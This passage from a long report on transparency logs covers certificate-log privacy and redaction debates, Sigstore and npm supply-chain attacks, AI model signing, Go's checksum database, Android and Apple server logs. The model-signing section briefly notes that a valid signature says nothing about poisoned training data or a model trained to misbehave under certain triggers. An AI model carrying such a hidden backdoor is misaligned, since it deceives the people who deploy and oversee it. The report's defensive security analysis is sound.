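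In later tests, requests reached new sites sooner. Zdrnja (2023), in *Survival time for web sites*, obtained a certificate for a new site and watched a live feed of the logs. The first request came within about a second of the certificate appearing in the feed. In the next second, the same machine requested more than a dozen pages and files, including `.env` and `.git/config`, where careless developers leave passwords. Zdrnja took this as a sign that attackers watch the logs, although he traced the scan to LeakIX, a scanning service.

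The logs matter more as the internet moves to IPv6, which has too many addresses for anyone to try them all. In 2018 Scheitle and colleagues gave each decoy its own IPv6 address, and only the CA's checking server contacted those addresses. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) reported about 300 scanners that probed decoy IPv6 networks only after the certificates came out, the first seven seconds after issuance. Certificates for subdomains did little to attract scanners.

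Crawlers that gather web pages for AI companies may also be reading the logs. In *OpenAI Appears to Scrape Certificate Transparency Logs for New Websites to Crawl*, pavel_lishin relayed one site owner's account of OpenAI's crawler requesting a file almost as soon as a new certificate existed.

### Taking over unfinished websites

A freshly uploaded copy of the website software WordPress shows a set-up page with no password, and whoever opens it first can finish the installation. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Transparency data is used to compromise WordPress before installation* explains that this used to be a small risk because owners normally finished within minutes and nobody else knew the site existed. Now many owners get a certificate first, and its log entry makes the site's existence public while the set-up page is still open.

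Hanno Böck described the attack at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2017 and said it could find a new WordPress site within thirty minutes, according to Doc Pop (2017) in *Doc Pop's News Drop*. PortSwigger's *WordPress sites getting hacked within seconds of TLS certificates being issued* reported that attackers were later using it. On Let's Encrypt's forum, Pavel described bots using the installation files on clients' new sites minutes after the certificate appeared (*Hacked new wordpress sites, because LE is created*). Kondracki and colleagues advised owners to secure the site before requesting the certificate.

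### Proposals to redact names

Large organisations wanted a way to keep host names out of the logs. Under redaction, the CA would replace the private parts of a name in the precertificate, so that `top.secret.example.com` might appear in the log as `?.?.example.com`. Google's Eran Messeri listed the successive designs for the IETF working group in Messeri, *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*:

1. Replace each private label with a question mark.
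2. Replace it with its hash.
3. Add a random value, called a salt, before hashing, and put the salt in the precertificate.
4. Put the salt in the final certificate instead.

Each step fixes a weakness in the one before. With question marks, many certificates can match one precertificate, a drawback that IETF's *The State of the Redaction Discussion* also lists. A CA could log one entry and issue a certificate for a different name. A hash ties the entry to a single name, but anyone can hash "vpn", "mail" and other likely words until one matches. A salt in the precertificate stops people from preparing those hashes in advance, but they can still read the salt in the log and guess. Only a salt kept out of the log prevents guessing. Messeri said that there was no agreement on what was practical, and that CAs and browser makers were both unhappy.

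None of the redaction designs could stop someone else from publishing a redacted name. A site sends its certificate to every visitor, and anyone may submit a certificate to a log. The inventor of the mechanism conceded in *redacted names and my proposal* (2014) that logging the final certificate would make the redacted names public. Mozilla's summary of the debate, *CA/CT Redaction*, reports that some certificates with redacted entries had already appeared in the logs in full.

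### Why Chrome refused redacted entries

The question became urgent in 2016, when Google was about to require Symantec to log every certificate. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, asked for views on several options. He ruled out unlimited redaction because a CA could then log a certificate as `*.?.com`, and no monitor could tell whose it was. A compromise would have let CAs hide only the labels to the left of `secret.example.com`, so that one label beyond the registered domain stayed visible. Domain owners had told Sleevi that `?.example.com` was too vague, since it might mean the main website, the mail server or a test machine, each run by a different team. Ben Laurie suggested letting domain owners set the policy and request revocation of certificates with too much hidden.

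Two months later, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Name Redaction* that Chrome would not accept redacted entries, though Google might reconsider if somebody solved the problems. Richard Salz, who supported redaction, said the outcome had seemed settled from the start, but Sleevi denied this. Symantec put its redacted precertificates in Deneb, a separate log that Chrome did not recognise. Andrew Ayer soon found one of them in two logs that Chrome did recognise. Someone other than Symantec may have put it there, since anybody can copy an entry from one log to another.

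Supporters of redaction argued that it would hide only a few labels and leave every other field open to inspection. According to Mozilla's summary, opponents replied that an outsider who saw a redacted label under example.com could not tell whether the certificate was for a forthcoming product or had been wrongly issued for the main website. Redaction would also have hidden names with spaces or forbidden characters, and participants on Mozilla's policy list later found names with spaces among Fina's certificates.

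Redaction could also have hidden phishing. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 suspicious names in the logs that imitated five well-known services, such as `appleid.apple.com-7etr6eti.gq`. The registered domain is only `com-7etr6eti.gq`, so a CA that redacted everything before it would have hidden the part that imitates Apple.

Domain owners would have needed a way to find out what a redacted entry contained. Letting the applicant veto disclosure would have allowed an attacker who had obtained the certificate to block the owner's request, but without a veto, somebody might have used the procedure to expose names that the owner had good reason to hide. Supporters of redaction pointed out that owners also need the CA's help when they find an unfamiliar certificate that isn't redacted.

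Stradling and Messeri (2017) moved redaction into a separate draft, which expired that July. Version 2.0 of the standard, by Laurie and colleagues, requires a precertificate to match the final certificate except for the proof of logging, so names cannot be hidden. Saba Eskandarian, Messeri and others proposed logging the registered domain with a cryptographic commitment to the subdomain, similar to a salted hash. The site would reveal the subdomain only to its visitors. Roberts and Levin thought this could have concealed most of what they found, but the timing of entries would still have shown how fast a site was growing.

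### Wildcards, private CAs and opting out

Chromium's guide offers other ways to keep names private. The simplest is a wildcard certificate for `*.example.com`, which covers `mail.example.com` and any other name one level down, but not `www.user.example.com`, which would need another certificate. Unlike a redacted entry, a wildcard entry shows the certificate's full scope, so the domain's owner can judge the certificate. *Structure and Origin of CT Based Domain Lists* (Lehle, Sattler and Zirngibl, 2023) reports that wildcards made up 18.0 per cent of the names in a list compiled from the logs. But if several servers share a wildcard certificate and its key, an attacker who breaks into one can impersonate them all.

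An organisation can instead run a private CA and install its root on its own devices. Browsers don't require logging for these certificates, and logs don't accept them. This suits an office network but not a public website. Makers of internet-connected devices objected that private roots might not work with ordinary browsers. According to Mozilla's summary, Google wanted such devices to use private roots anyway, because devices that nobody updates had held back earlier improvements to the web's cryptography.

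Until Google ended the option in June 2026, a customer could also ask a public CA not to log a certificate. Chrome accepted such a certificate only on devices whose administrator had turned off the logging check. An instructor at SANS, a security training organisation, had called opting out a bad idea because a malicious customer would certainly choose it.

### Who can check a hidden entry

A log can hide some fields without much loss. Go's log publishes only a fingerprint of each module's code, which is all a reader needs to spot a conflict. Merkle Tree Certificates would hide public keys in the same way, which would mainly inconvenience researchers. Host names are harder to hide because domain owners have to check them.

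| What the log publishes | What any reader learns | Who can recognise a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| The whole entry | Everything in it | Anyone who knows what should be there |
| The registered domain, with the rest hidden | Which domain got a certificate, and when | The domain's owner, by comparing it with their own orders |
| Only a salted hash of the entry | How many entries there are, and when they arrived | Somebody who already has the entry and the salt |
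| The entry in encrypted form | How many entries there are, and when they arrived | Whoever holds the key |

Inclusion and consistency proofs work in all four cases, since they use only hashes, and witnesses could cosign any of these logs. An owner who kept good records could still monitor a log with partly hidden entries. Cloudflare, for example, recognises its own certificates by their public keys. But strangers found many of the wrongly issued certificates described earlier because they could read the entries. Ayer found CrossCert's certificates by searching for words such as "test", and he would have found far fewer if CrossCert had been able to hide the names. Encrypted messaging services accept a similar limit on what outsiders can find, since they hide most entries and let users check their own.

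Deleting log entries later does not restore privacy. Merkle Tree Certificates would let CAs save storage by deleting expired entries while keeping the hashes that newer proofs need. But monitors would have copied the entries long before, much as Valsorda copied Google's mirrors of old logs. Roberts and Levin found what appeared to be usernames in certificates for websites that no longer existed.

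## Sigstore and the logging of signatures on software and AI models

Programmers download other people's code as packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Sigstore is a free service that lets publishers sign these packages and records each signature in a transparency log, so that a project can find signatures somebody else made in its name. Before Sigstore, a publisher had to keep a private key safe for years and get the matching public key to every user, which many never managed to do. PyPI (2024) reviewed the old-style signatures on its packages and found that neither it nor its users could verify many of them.

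### One signature, step by step

Sigstore's method, keyless signing, uses a key pair for one signature and then throws the private key away. The signer logs in to prove who they are. A signer can be a person with an email address or an automated workflow, a script on a service such as GitHub Actions that builds and releases a project's software. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study with 17 practitioners, sets out the main parts of the process:

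1. The signer gets a login token from a provider that Sigstore accepts. A person's token contains an email address. A workflow's token identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag of the code.
2. Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, creates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *A Free-to-Use CA For Code Signing*. Fulcio has its own certificate log as well.
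4. Cosign signs the file with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. The publisher distributes the signature, certificate and proof along with the file.

The user's software then checks that the certificate came from Fulcio, that the signature matches the file, that Rekor logged it, and that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The user also has to specify the expected identity and login provider. Otherwise, the check shows only that somebody signed the file, which anybody with an email account can do.

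### Why a ten-minute certificate needs an outside clock

A user may install a package years after its certificate expired, so the verifier needs to check whether the certificate was valid when the package was signed. The signer's own date can't prove this, because somebody who recovered an old private key could sign malware today and date it within the certificate's original ten-minute validity period. In the first version of Rekor, the log therefore supplied the time. Google similarly relies on logs when it uses the earliest SCT to date a certificate.

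Relying on the log's timestamps means trusting its operator to record the time accurately. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that nobody can alter the timestamps later, but that the operator could much more easily fake one within a short period.

Rekor's second version, released in October 2025, moved this job to a separate timestamp service. The log no longer signs the time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes several other changes:

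- Like the newer certificate logs, Rekor now publishes its tree as fixed files and replies only when a new entry is in the tree.
- It accepts two kinds of entry, one for signed files and one for signed statements about files. Sigstore removed nine others that few people used.
- Each new log has its own address, and Sigstore will freeze old logs as it opens new ones.
- The search index has gone. Sigstore plans a replacement whose answers users can verify.

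Version 2.0.1 of the software added witness support a month later, on 10 November, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The first version of the log is still running, and Sigstore has promised a year's notice before freezing it.

Monitoring is harder for now because the new log has no index. Projects could query the old log by public key or by file, but a monitor of the new log has to download the entries and search them itself. Sigstore recommends a program called rekor-monitor for this.

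### What the entries are, who adds them and who reads them

A Rekor entry records that a certain identity signed a file with a certain hash, but it doesn't include the file. Readers who want to know whether the software is malicious have to get it from the registry, which may already have deleted it. The new version of Rekor also doesn't store attestations, which are signed statements about a file. The most common kind, provenance, describes which workflow built the file and from which version of the source code.

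Anyone can add entries to Sigstore's public log, and some proposals would use it to store receipts for AI agents' actions. Fulcio gives certificates to any identity that logs in successfully, so if somebody signs malware there is no company to punish, unlike when a CA misbehaves.

The people with the most reason to read Sigstore's log are those whose identities appear in it, as domain owners are for certificate logs. According to Sigstore's documentation, the log's long-term protection "requires that the log is monitored". Monitoring is harder for a busy project than for a small website, because the project's workflow may sign many files a week under the same identity.

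Alerting on any change of signing identity produces too many alerts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this on the release histories of packages from several registries. A rule that compared the full signing identity with earlier ones raised an alert for 75.8 per cent of packages that had at least two keyless signatures, mainly because the certificate names the branch or tag and many projects create a new tag for every release.

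### How many projects sign, and how many users check

Adoption figures vary widely because they count different things:

| What was counted | Share signed through Sigstore or similar |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems, by latest release | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Sampled npm packages with regular releases, counting any release | 43% |
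| Sampled PyPI packages with regular releases, counting any release | 40% |
| Sampled RubyGems releases | 5.9% |
| Sampled Maven Central (Java) releases | 0.1% |

The first figure comes from PyPI (2025), the second from *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from Santos-Grueiro, whose samples favour packages that publish often. Most packages in a registry are unsigned, many because nobody has updated them for years, while active projects sign far more often.

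Much of the growth has come from tools that create provenance by default. Under trusted publishing, a registry accepts uploads from a workflow the project has named in advance, so the project doesn't need to store a password or long-lived token. npm's tools create provenance automatically for packages published this way, and PyPI's standard GitHub workflow does the same. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. A year earlier, Sigstore had counted about 20,000 attestations on PyPI, where just over 5 per cent of the 360 most popular projects had them.

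PyPI verifies attestations when it receives them, but users have no comparable default check when they install packages, because an installer can't refuse everything unsigned while most packages are unsigned. Some software update systems reject anything missing from a log, but they distribute software from a single publisher or a closed set of publishers.

Since November 2025, users of the package manager pnpm have been able to turn on a policy that rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that had enabled it. The policy blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those were blocked because of one legitimate security fix, semver 6.3.1, which a maintainer had published by hand. In response, 994 repositories made an exception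 for that release.

### Attacks that left a gap in the record

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions that installed a program giving the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared npm's public records for the genuine version 1.14.0 and the malicious version 1.14.1. The project's workflow had published 1.14.0 through trusted publishing. The attacker published 1.14.1 directly from the account, so its record did not show trusted publishing, and it listed a different email address for the maintainer.

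Anyone comparing the two versions could have seen immediately that the record was missing. The malicious versions still stayed up for about three hours, and nothing in the timeline indicates that the missing record raised the alarm. Another maintainer began to respond after 77 minutes. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity reported the compromise publicly, but the attacker also controlled the hijacked maintainer's GitHub account and deleted the researcher's first two reports. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, pointed out that the malicious versions also had no matching release on GitHub.

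The other malicious version, 0.30.4, also lacked a trusted-publishing record, but so did the genuine 0.30.3, because the project still published its older 0.x versions with a long-lived token.

GitHub, which owns npm, says that people treat it as a signal to investigate when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 to find out how often this signal exists. Only 17.5 per cent of the attacked packages had earlier releases with evidence to compare against, and two attack campaigns accounted for about half of the packages with such evidence.

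He also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. The pnpm policy would have flagged 17 of them, but in 15 of those cases the attacker had enough access to add the missing evidence and pass. Refusing every release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 without any signatures. That rule works only because somebody else finds the malware during the first day.

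### Attacks with a valid entry

An attacker who controls the build system can get a genuine signature. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, in six minutes. SLSA (2026), a project that grades how well build systems resist tampering, explained how:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges.
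2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that several workflows shared.
3. TanStack's real release workflow later loaded the files from the cache.
4. The malicious code read the workflow's login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The packages had valid provenance showing the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who required exactly the expected identity would have accepted them. The log entries were accurate about what they recorded, since TanStack's workflow had run and somebody had signed with its identity.

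An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 minutes, according to TanStack's own *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026). SLSA pointed out that both workflow runs had failed even though they produced packages. A monitor comparing npm's releases with GitHub's record of failed runs could have raised an alert within minutes, but the standard tools for checking provenance don't look at whether the run succeeded.

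The SLSA project also rejected reports that the packages had met its third level of build security. npm's provenance reaches the second level, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. The third level also requires that one build can't alter another's cache or access the signing credentials, and these requirements would have blocked this attack.

The same family of malware reached packages from AntV, a set of charting libraries, later that month. It used a real login token from the infected build system to get a real certificate, so the word "forge" is misleading in Microsoft's (2026) report that it could forge provenance through Sigstore. Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* found signatures made this way on only some of the packages. GitHub removed 640 malicious packages and cancelled 61,274 npm tokens.

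On 1 June attackers published malicious versions of Red Hat's packages for its cloud console. This time the signatures were valid, but the log entries contained a clue. The attackers had taken over a developer's GitHub account but could not change the project's protected main branch, so they created temporary branches, each with a fake release workflow. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) found that nine of these branches lasted between 1 and 73 seconds.

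npm accepted the uploads because trusted publishing checks the repository and the name of the workflow file, and doesn't check the branch unless the project sets up a further restriction. BoostSecurity inferred from the attack's success that Red Hat had not done so. The certificate did record the branch. For one package, Rekor shows a build from a branch called oidc-61fff775, which existed for about a second. The attacker deleted the branch and npm deleted the package, but the entry remains. BoostSecurity's summary was that "Nothing checked it."

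A Red Hat monitor with a list of approved release branches could have caught this at the first entry. It would also avoid most of the false alarms Santos-Grueiro measured, because it would accept the expected new tag for each release. Instead, the attacker remained active for about nine and a half hours. Red Hat's later bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), lists 32 affected packages and attributes the break-in to a malicious extension for the developer's code editor.

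None of these accounts attributes the discovery to anyone reading Rekor. In the Red Hat case, Rekor preserved a detail that the attacker had tried to erase. The log served as evidence afterwards, much as the certificate logs did once Fina's certificates had come to light.

### What could catch a bad build

Independent rebuilding can test whether a package matches its published source, which a signature can't. Someone else builds the package from that source on a clean machine and compares the result with the released package. Malicious code that entered through TanStack's cache would not appear in the clean copy, so the two packages would differ.

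However, honest builds often differ too. Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that finds a package's source code, rebuilds it with standard tools and compares the contents, ignoring trivial differences such as file dates. They studied 34,005 packages from four registries. Between 53 and 87 per cent of the completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. Most mismatches came from changed versions of build tools, files that the release workflow had generated, and edits to the source. Provenance helps by identifying the exact source code, but it doesn't record everything needed to repeat the build. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look closer, but at current rates there would be too many to investigate them all.

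GitHub has responded to the attacks mostly by making publishing harder and updates slower, with measures that don't depend on anyone reading a log. In June 2026, it stopped less trusted workflows from changing shared caches, which closes the route into TanStack's release workflow. Since May, npm has also let maintainers require a person to approve each release with a second login factor. BoostSecurity thought this would have stopped the attack on Red Hat, but few maintainers are likely to turn it on. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating tool, now waits three days before proposing a new release, unless the release fixes a security flaw.

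### Signing AI models

An AI model is distributed as a set of files, the largest of which hold its weights, the numbers that training produced. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing these files (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A specification followed in June, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

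The tool hashes every file in the model and writes a manifest listing each file's path and hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The publisher signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole model. Anyone with a copy can hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest. Changing a single weight, renaming a file or removing one makes the check fail. The method doesn't depend on the files' contents, so a publisher could sign a dataset in the same way. NVIDIA uses it for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

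A signed model does not have to appear in any public log. The specification lets publishers sign through Sigstore, with their own certificate, or with an ordinary key pair (OpenSSF). A thief who stole an ordinary key could sign a substitute model and show it to one victim, and the publisher would have no public log in which to find it.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer names Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, as another adopter. Users don't necessarily check the signatures. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate task that requires the user to install another program. Checksums catch a damaged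 download, but an attacker able to replace the files at their source might be able to replace the checksums as well.

A verified signature establishes only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It is just as valid if somebody poisoned the training data or the developer trained the model to behave badly under certain conditions. It also doesn't connect a model to the one it was trained from. Training a published model further produces new weights with new hashes, and the new signature need not mention the original. People who use a model through a company's website or API never receive the files, so they can't check them against a signature.

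In a draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif proposes to fill some of these gaps with a chain of signed statements, each referring to the one before, that runs from the training data through the model to each output. This would let an outsider check that an answer came from a model with a particular stated history. But the developer would be signing statements about its own work, and a hash of a dataset can't show that the developer used no other data.

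## Logs that show everyone receives the same software

Software vendors sign their updates, and a phone or computer installs an update if the signature is valid. The signature doesn't show that other customers received the same file. Somebody who has stolen the signing key, or a vendor under a government order, can sign an altered copy and send it to a single person. Researchers who examine the ordinary version won't see the alteration.

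In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write and sign special software that would help the bureau break into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Dahlberg cited the case in *Follow up from weekly meet* as one that a log of software updates would have made visible.

With such a log, the vendor publishes the hash of every release, and the device refuses any update without proof that it was logged. An altered copy has a different hash, so the attacker has to publish an entry for it. If the attacker stole the key, the vendor can spot an entry that isn't on its own list of releases. If the vendor is cooperating with the attacker, outsiders have to notice an entry that matches no public release, and they can examine the software only if they can get a copy. The FBI also had the San Bernardino phone, which was cut off from other people, so it could not have compared checkpoints with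 anyone. Dahlberg therefore favoured witnesses, whose cosignatures can arrive with the update.

Engineers proposed several versions of this idea before it came into wide use. *WAIT* (2021) describes Mozilla's early plan to tie each release to a certificate that the updater could look up in the existing certificate logs. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) presents a log for APT, a Linux package manager, and tests it on two years of real updates. The test revealed numerous anomalies, including programs with no source code available.

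### Go's checksum database

Programmers who use the Go language import modules directly from sites such as GitHub. The go command, which downloads and builds the code, saves each module's hash in a project file called go.sum, and later downloads of that version have to match. Before 2019, the go command trusted the first download. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) suggested a public log of hashes that it could consult for that first download. The proposal defined a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Module authors therefore don't need signing keys, and even they can't change a version after publishing it.

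The go command has used the database by default since version 1.13, according to The Go Blog. When a programmer adds or updates a public module, it works as follows:

1. The go command looks for the version in go.sum. If the hash is there, it doesn't contact the database.
2. Otherwise it asks the database, which returns the hash, the entry's position in the log and a checkpoint. If nobody has asked for this version before, the database downloads the code and adds an entry.
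3. The go command checks that the entry is in the log and that the log is consistent with the last checkpoint it saved.
4. It compares the logged hash with the hash of the code it downloaded.
5. If a check fails or the database doesn't answer, the download fails and the build stops.

The last rule stops an attacker from bypassing the log by blocking the connection to it, but it also means programmers have to list their private modules as exceptions. Clearing the go command's cache doesn't delete the saved checkpoint, so the operator of a split view would still have to recognise the victim on every visit. Go makes that harder by reading the log as tiles, because a request for a full tile doesn't reveal which checkpoint the client last saw.

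Google runs the database, and Ayer has checked it since 2020 with his auditor, Source Spotter. Go users can upload their checkpoints to Source Spotter. Module authors can also watch the log, and Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends that they set up alerts for versions they did not release.

The log doesn't show whether the code is safe. In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, Valsorda describes an attacker who published a malicious module that imitated BoltDB, a database package, and then replaced the code on GitHub with a harmless version. The go command kept delivering the malicious code because its hash was the one in the log, while anyone who read the module on GitHub saw only the harmless version. Every user of the go command received the same code, which is what the log is meant to ensure. Valsorda advises reviewing the copy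 that the go command downloads, since GitHub doesn't check its pages against the log.

### Rebuilding software to see what is in it

Go modules are source code, so a reviewer can read exactly what the log's hash covers. Most other software reaches users as a binary, a compiled file that is very hard to read. If a vendor logs only the binary's hash, users can confirm that they all have the same file, but not that it matches the vendor's published source code.

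If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to exactly the same bytes, anyone with the source can rebuild the software and check it against the log. If the rebuilt copy's hash matches the logged one, any backdoor must be in the source, where reviewers can look for it.

Go's compiler and related tools have been reproducible since version 1.21. This matters because the go command automatically downloads and runs a newer copy of them when a module needs one. Google publishes its own checks, but Ayer wanted somebody outside Google to repeat them. He explained in *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (agwa.name, 2025) that Source Spotter now recompiles every release in the log. By the end of October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672.

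Go's compiler is written in Go, so a backdoor in an old compiler could insert itself into each new one. To guard against this, Ayer started from a version old enough to build with a C compiler and worked forward through later versions. He repeated the process on two Linux systems with two C compilers and got identical bytes every time. Google's macOS releases contain signatures that only Google can make, so Source Spotter removes them before comparing builds. It also makes an exception for version 1.9.2rc2, which Google released by mistake and can't delete from the log.

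One gap is that Google could give source code with a backdoor to Source Spotter and nobody else, which is a version of the original attack. Ayer publishes the hash of every source archive he builds so that other people can compare it with theirs.

### Google's logs for Android

Each time a Pixel phone starts, it checks that its operating system carries Google's signature. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) announced a public log of official system images to defend against someone who has stolen the signing key. Google adds entries to the log in a separate process from signing, so the thief would have to compromise both. Each entry contains the version's name and a digest, which is a hash of the data used in the start-up check.

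The owner has to check the log because the phone doesn't. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* tells the owner to connect the phone to a computer, install several developer tools, read the two values from the phone and run a program that checks whether the log contains them. A compromised phone might report the digest of a genuine image, and Google refers anyone who wants the highest confidence to a longer procedure. Google says outside parties continually check that the log only grows.

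In May 2026 Google added logs for its own Android apps and for Mainline modules, the parts of Android that update through its app store. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". Each entry records a file's hash, the type of hash, the package name and the version number. The first apps log held 1,797,152 entries when Google replaced it in the third quarter of 2026.

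The logs leave out apps that Google last updated before May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. They also leave out preinstalled modules because, according to Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency*, the Pixel log already covers them, but that doesn't help owners of other brands. Google told Help Net Security that it was working to include outside developers.

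Google also says that any attempt to release a one-off build will be detectable. But phones install Google's apps without checking the log, so to detect such a build somebody would have to examine the phone that received it. If Google logged the build, under a court order for example, outsiders would see one more hash among more than a million and would not have the file. Google says it separates writing code from building and signing it, so that no employee can release software alone. It plans to have witnesses cosign the logs for apps and modules but has not yet done so. None of its accounts describes a log exposing an unauthorised build.

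### Sigsum

Sigsum is a signature-logging system open to any software publisher. Its designers assumed a stronger attacker than Google did. In Sigsum's early design document, the attacker controls the publisher's signing key and release systems as well as the log's key and servers. The design counts as secure if a monitor can still discover every signature that a user would accept. That depends on the witnesses, because they are the only part of the design the attacker doesn't control.

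A Sigsum entry contains only a checksum of the data, the publisher's signature on it, and a hash of the publisher's public key. The log computes the checksum itself by hashing whatever the publisher submits, which makes it hard for anyone to plant chosen text in the open log. It stores a hash of the key rather than the key itself so that a careless user can't pick up an untrusted key from the log. Publishers must also show that they control a domain name, which lets the operator limit how much each one submits.

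Sigsum has no equivalent of the SCT. The publisher waits for an inclusion proof and enough cosignatures, then distributes them with the software, so even an offline device can check them. Publishers monitor the log by looking for their own key. If they find a signature they did not make, somebody else has used the key. Monitoring is harder for outsiders because an entry doesn't identify the publisher, the product or where to find the file.

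Sigsum's log protocol is now stable, and Rudberg lists two production logs, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad. The design document cites attacks on other systems, such as SolarWinds, as motivation.

Many devices can't check proofs of logging because they are too limited or have to follow another standard. *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* (Möller, 2026) introduced a tool for these cases in April 2026, and the project released it in June. The publisher keeps the signing key in a small security device that signs only what is already in a Sigsum log. Other systems then check an ordinary signature, as they do now. They have to trust that the publisher keeps the key in such a device, because the signature doesn't prove it.

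### Firmware for Linux computers

Firmware is the software built into a computer's components. Hardware makers upload updates to the Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS), which distributes them to many Linux users. *Firmware Attestation* (Hughes, 2018) describes how a user could confirm that the version a maker uploaded is the one running on their machine. Some devices can return a checksum of their firmware, and LVFS explains how to read the hash of start-up events that a PC's security chip keeps. These checks are optional. LVFS has a public log, according to Transparency.dev, but the documentation does not make logging a condition of installation.

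Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who posts as mjg59, wrote in March 2026 that a government targeting one user of a free operating system would have to compel the hardware maker to alter and sign the firmware, and also compel LVFS or the Linux distributor to deliver it (mjg59, 2026, *There is another varient of why an update might pose a threat*). He suggested having additional parties publish the hash of every update, which would serve much the same purpose as a log.

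### Apple's log of server software

A user can inspect their own phone, but not a company's server. Apple sends AI requests that are too demanding for its devices to servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, and promises that they keep no user data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a log supports the promise:

1. Apple publishes hashes of all the code that runs on the servers in an append-only log.
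2. Each server's security hardware produces a signed statement of the software it is running, known as an attestation.
3. The user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attestations match an entry in the log can read it.
4. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant update comes out earlier.

Devices enforce this automatically, as the go command does, so a server running secret software would not be able to read any requests. But outsiders may have to wait up to 90 days to examine software that is already handling requests.

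A match with the log also doesn't mean the software is free of flaws. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported a serious flaw in the program that sets up each server. It could have let an attacker write files with full privileges and undermine the privacy guarantees. A Sentry researcher found it using a simulated server that Apple provides for security testing, and Apple paid the researcher $150,000. The flaw was in software that Apple had published, so a device checking the log would have had no reason to reject it, but publication also let an outsider find the flaw.

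Apple releases only part of the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce its builds. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) therefore took apart the software on Apple's devices and sent the servers altered requests. The devices followed the published protocol and, as Apple had promised, the servers' answers did not depend on earlier requests. But the servers accepted one kind of access token with its signature blanked out. The published source contains a check for this, which seemed to be switched off. Tokens meant for a single use also worked between two and five times. Neither fault let the researchers read anyone's data, but the faults show that the servers don't always behave as the published source suggests.

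In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries and describes a second append-only record, which lists every Google machine in the system. This record is meant to expose hardware tampering, which a software log can't show. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and publish more details for researchers later in the year.

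## Key transparency in encrypted messaging

A messaging company can give every user the same app and still read one person's messages by handing out a false key. In end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, the sender's phone encrypts each message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's devices hold the private key that decrypts it. But the sender's phone gets the public key from the company's server. If the server supplies its own key instead, whoever controls the server can decrypt and read the message, encrypt it again with the real key and pass it on without either person noticing.

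Users of encrypted messaging can check that they have each other's correct keys by comparing a code that their apps compute from both people's keys, in person or over a call. The code changes whenever one of them adds a device or replaces a phone, and every pair of people in a group has a different one. Meta (2023) calculated that a group of 100 people would need 4,950 comparisons. Key transparency replaces these comparisons with a public, tamper-evident record of which key belongs to which account.

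### Why a list is not enough

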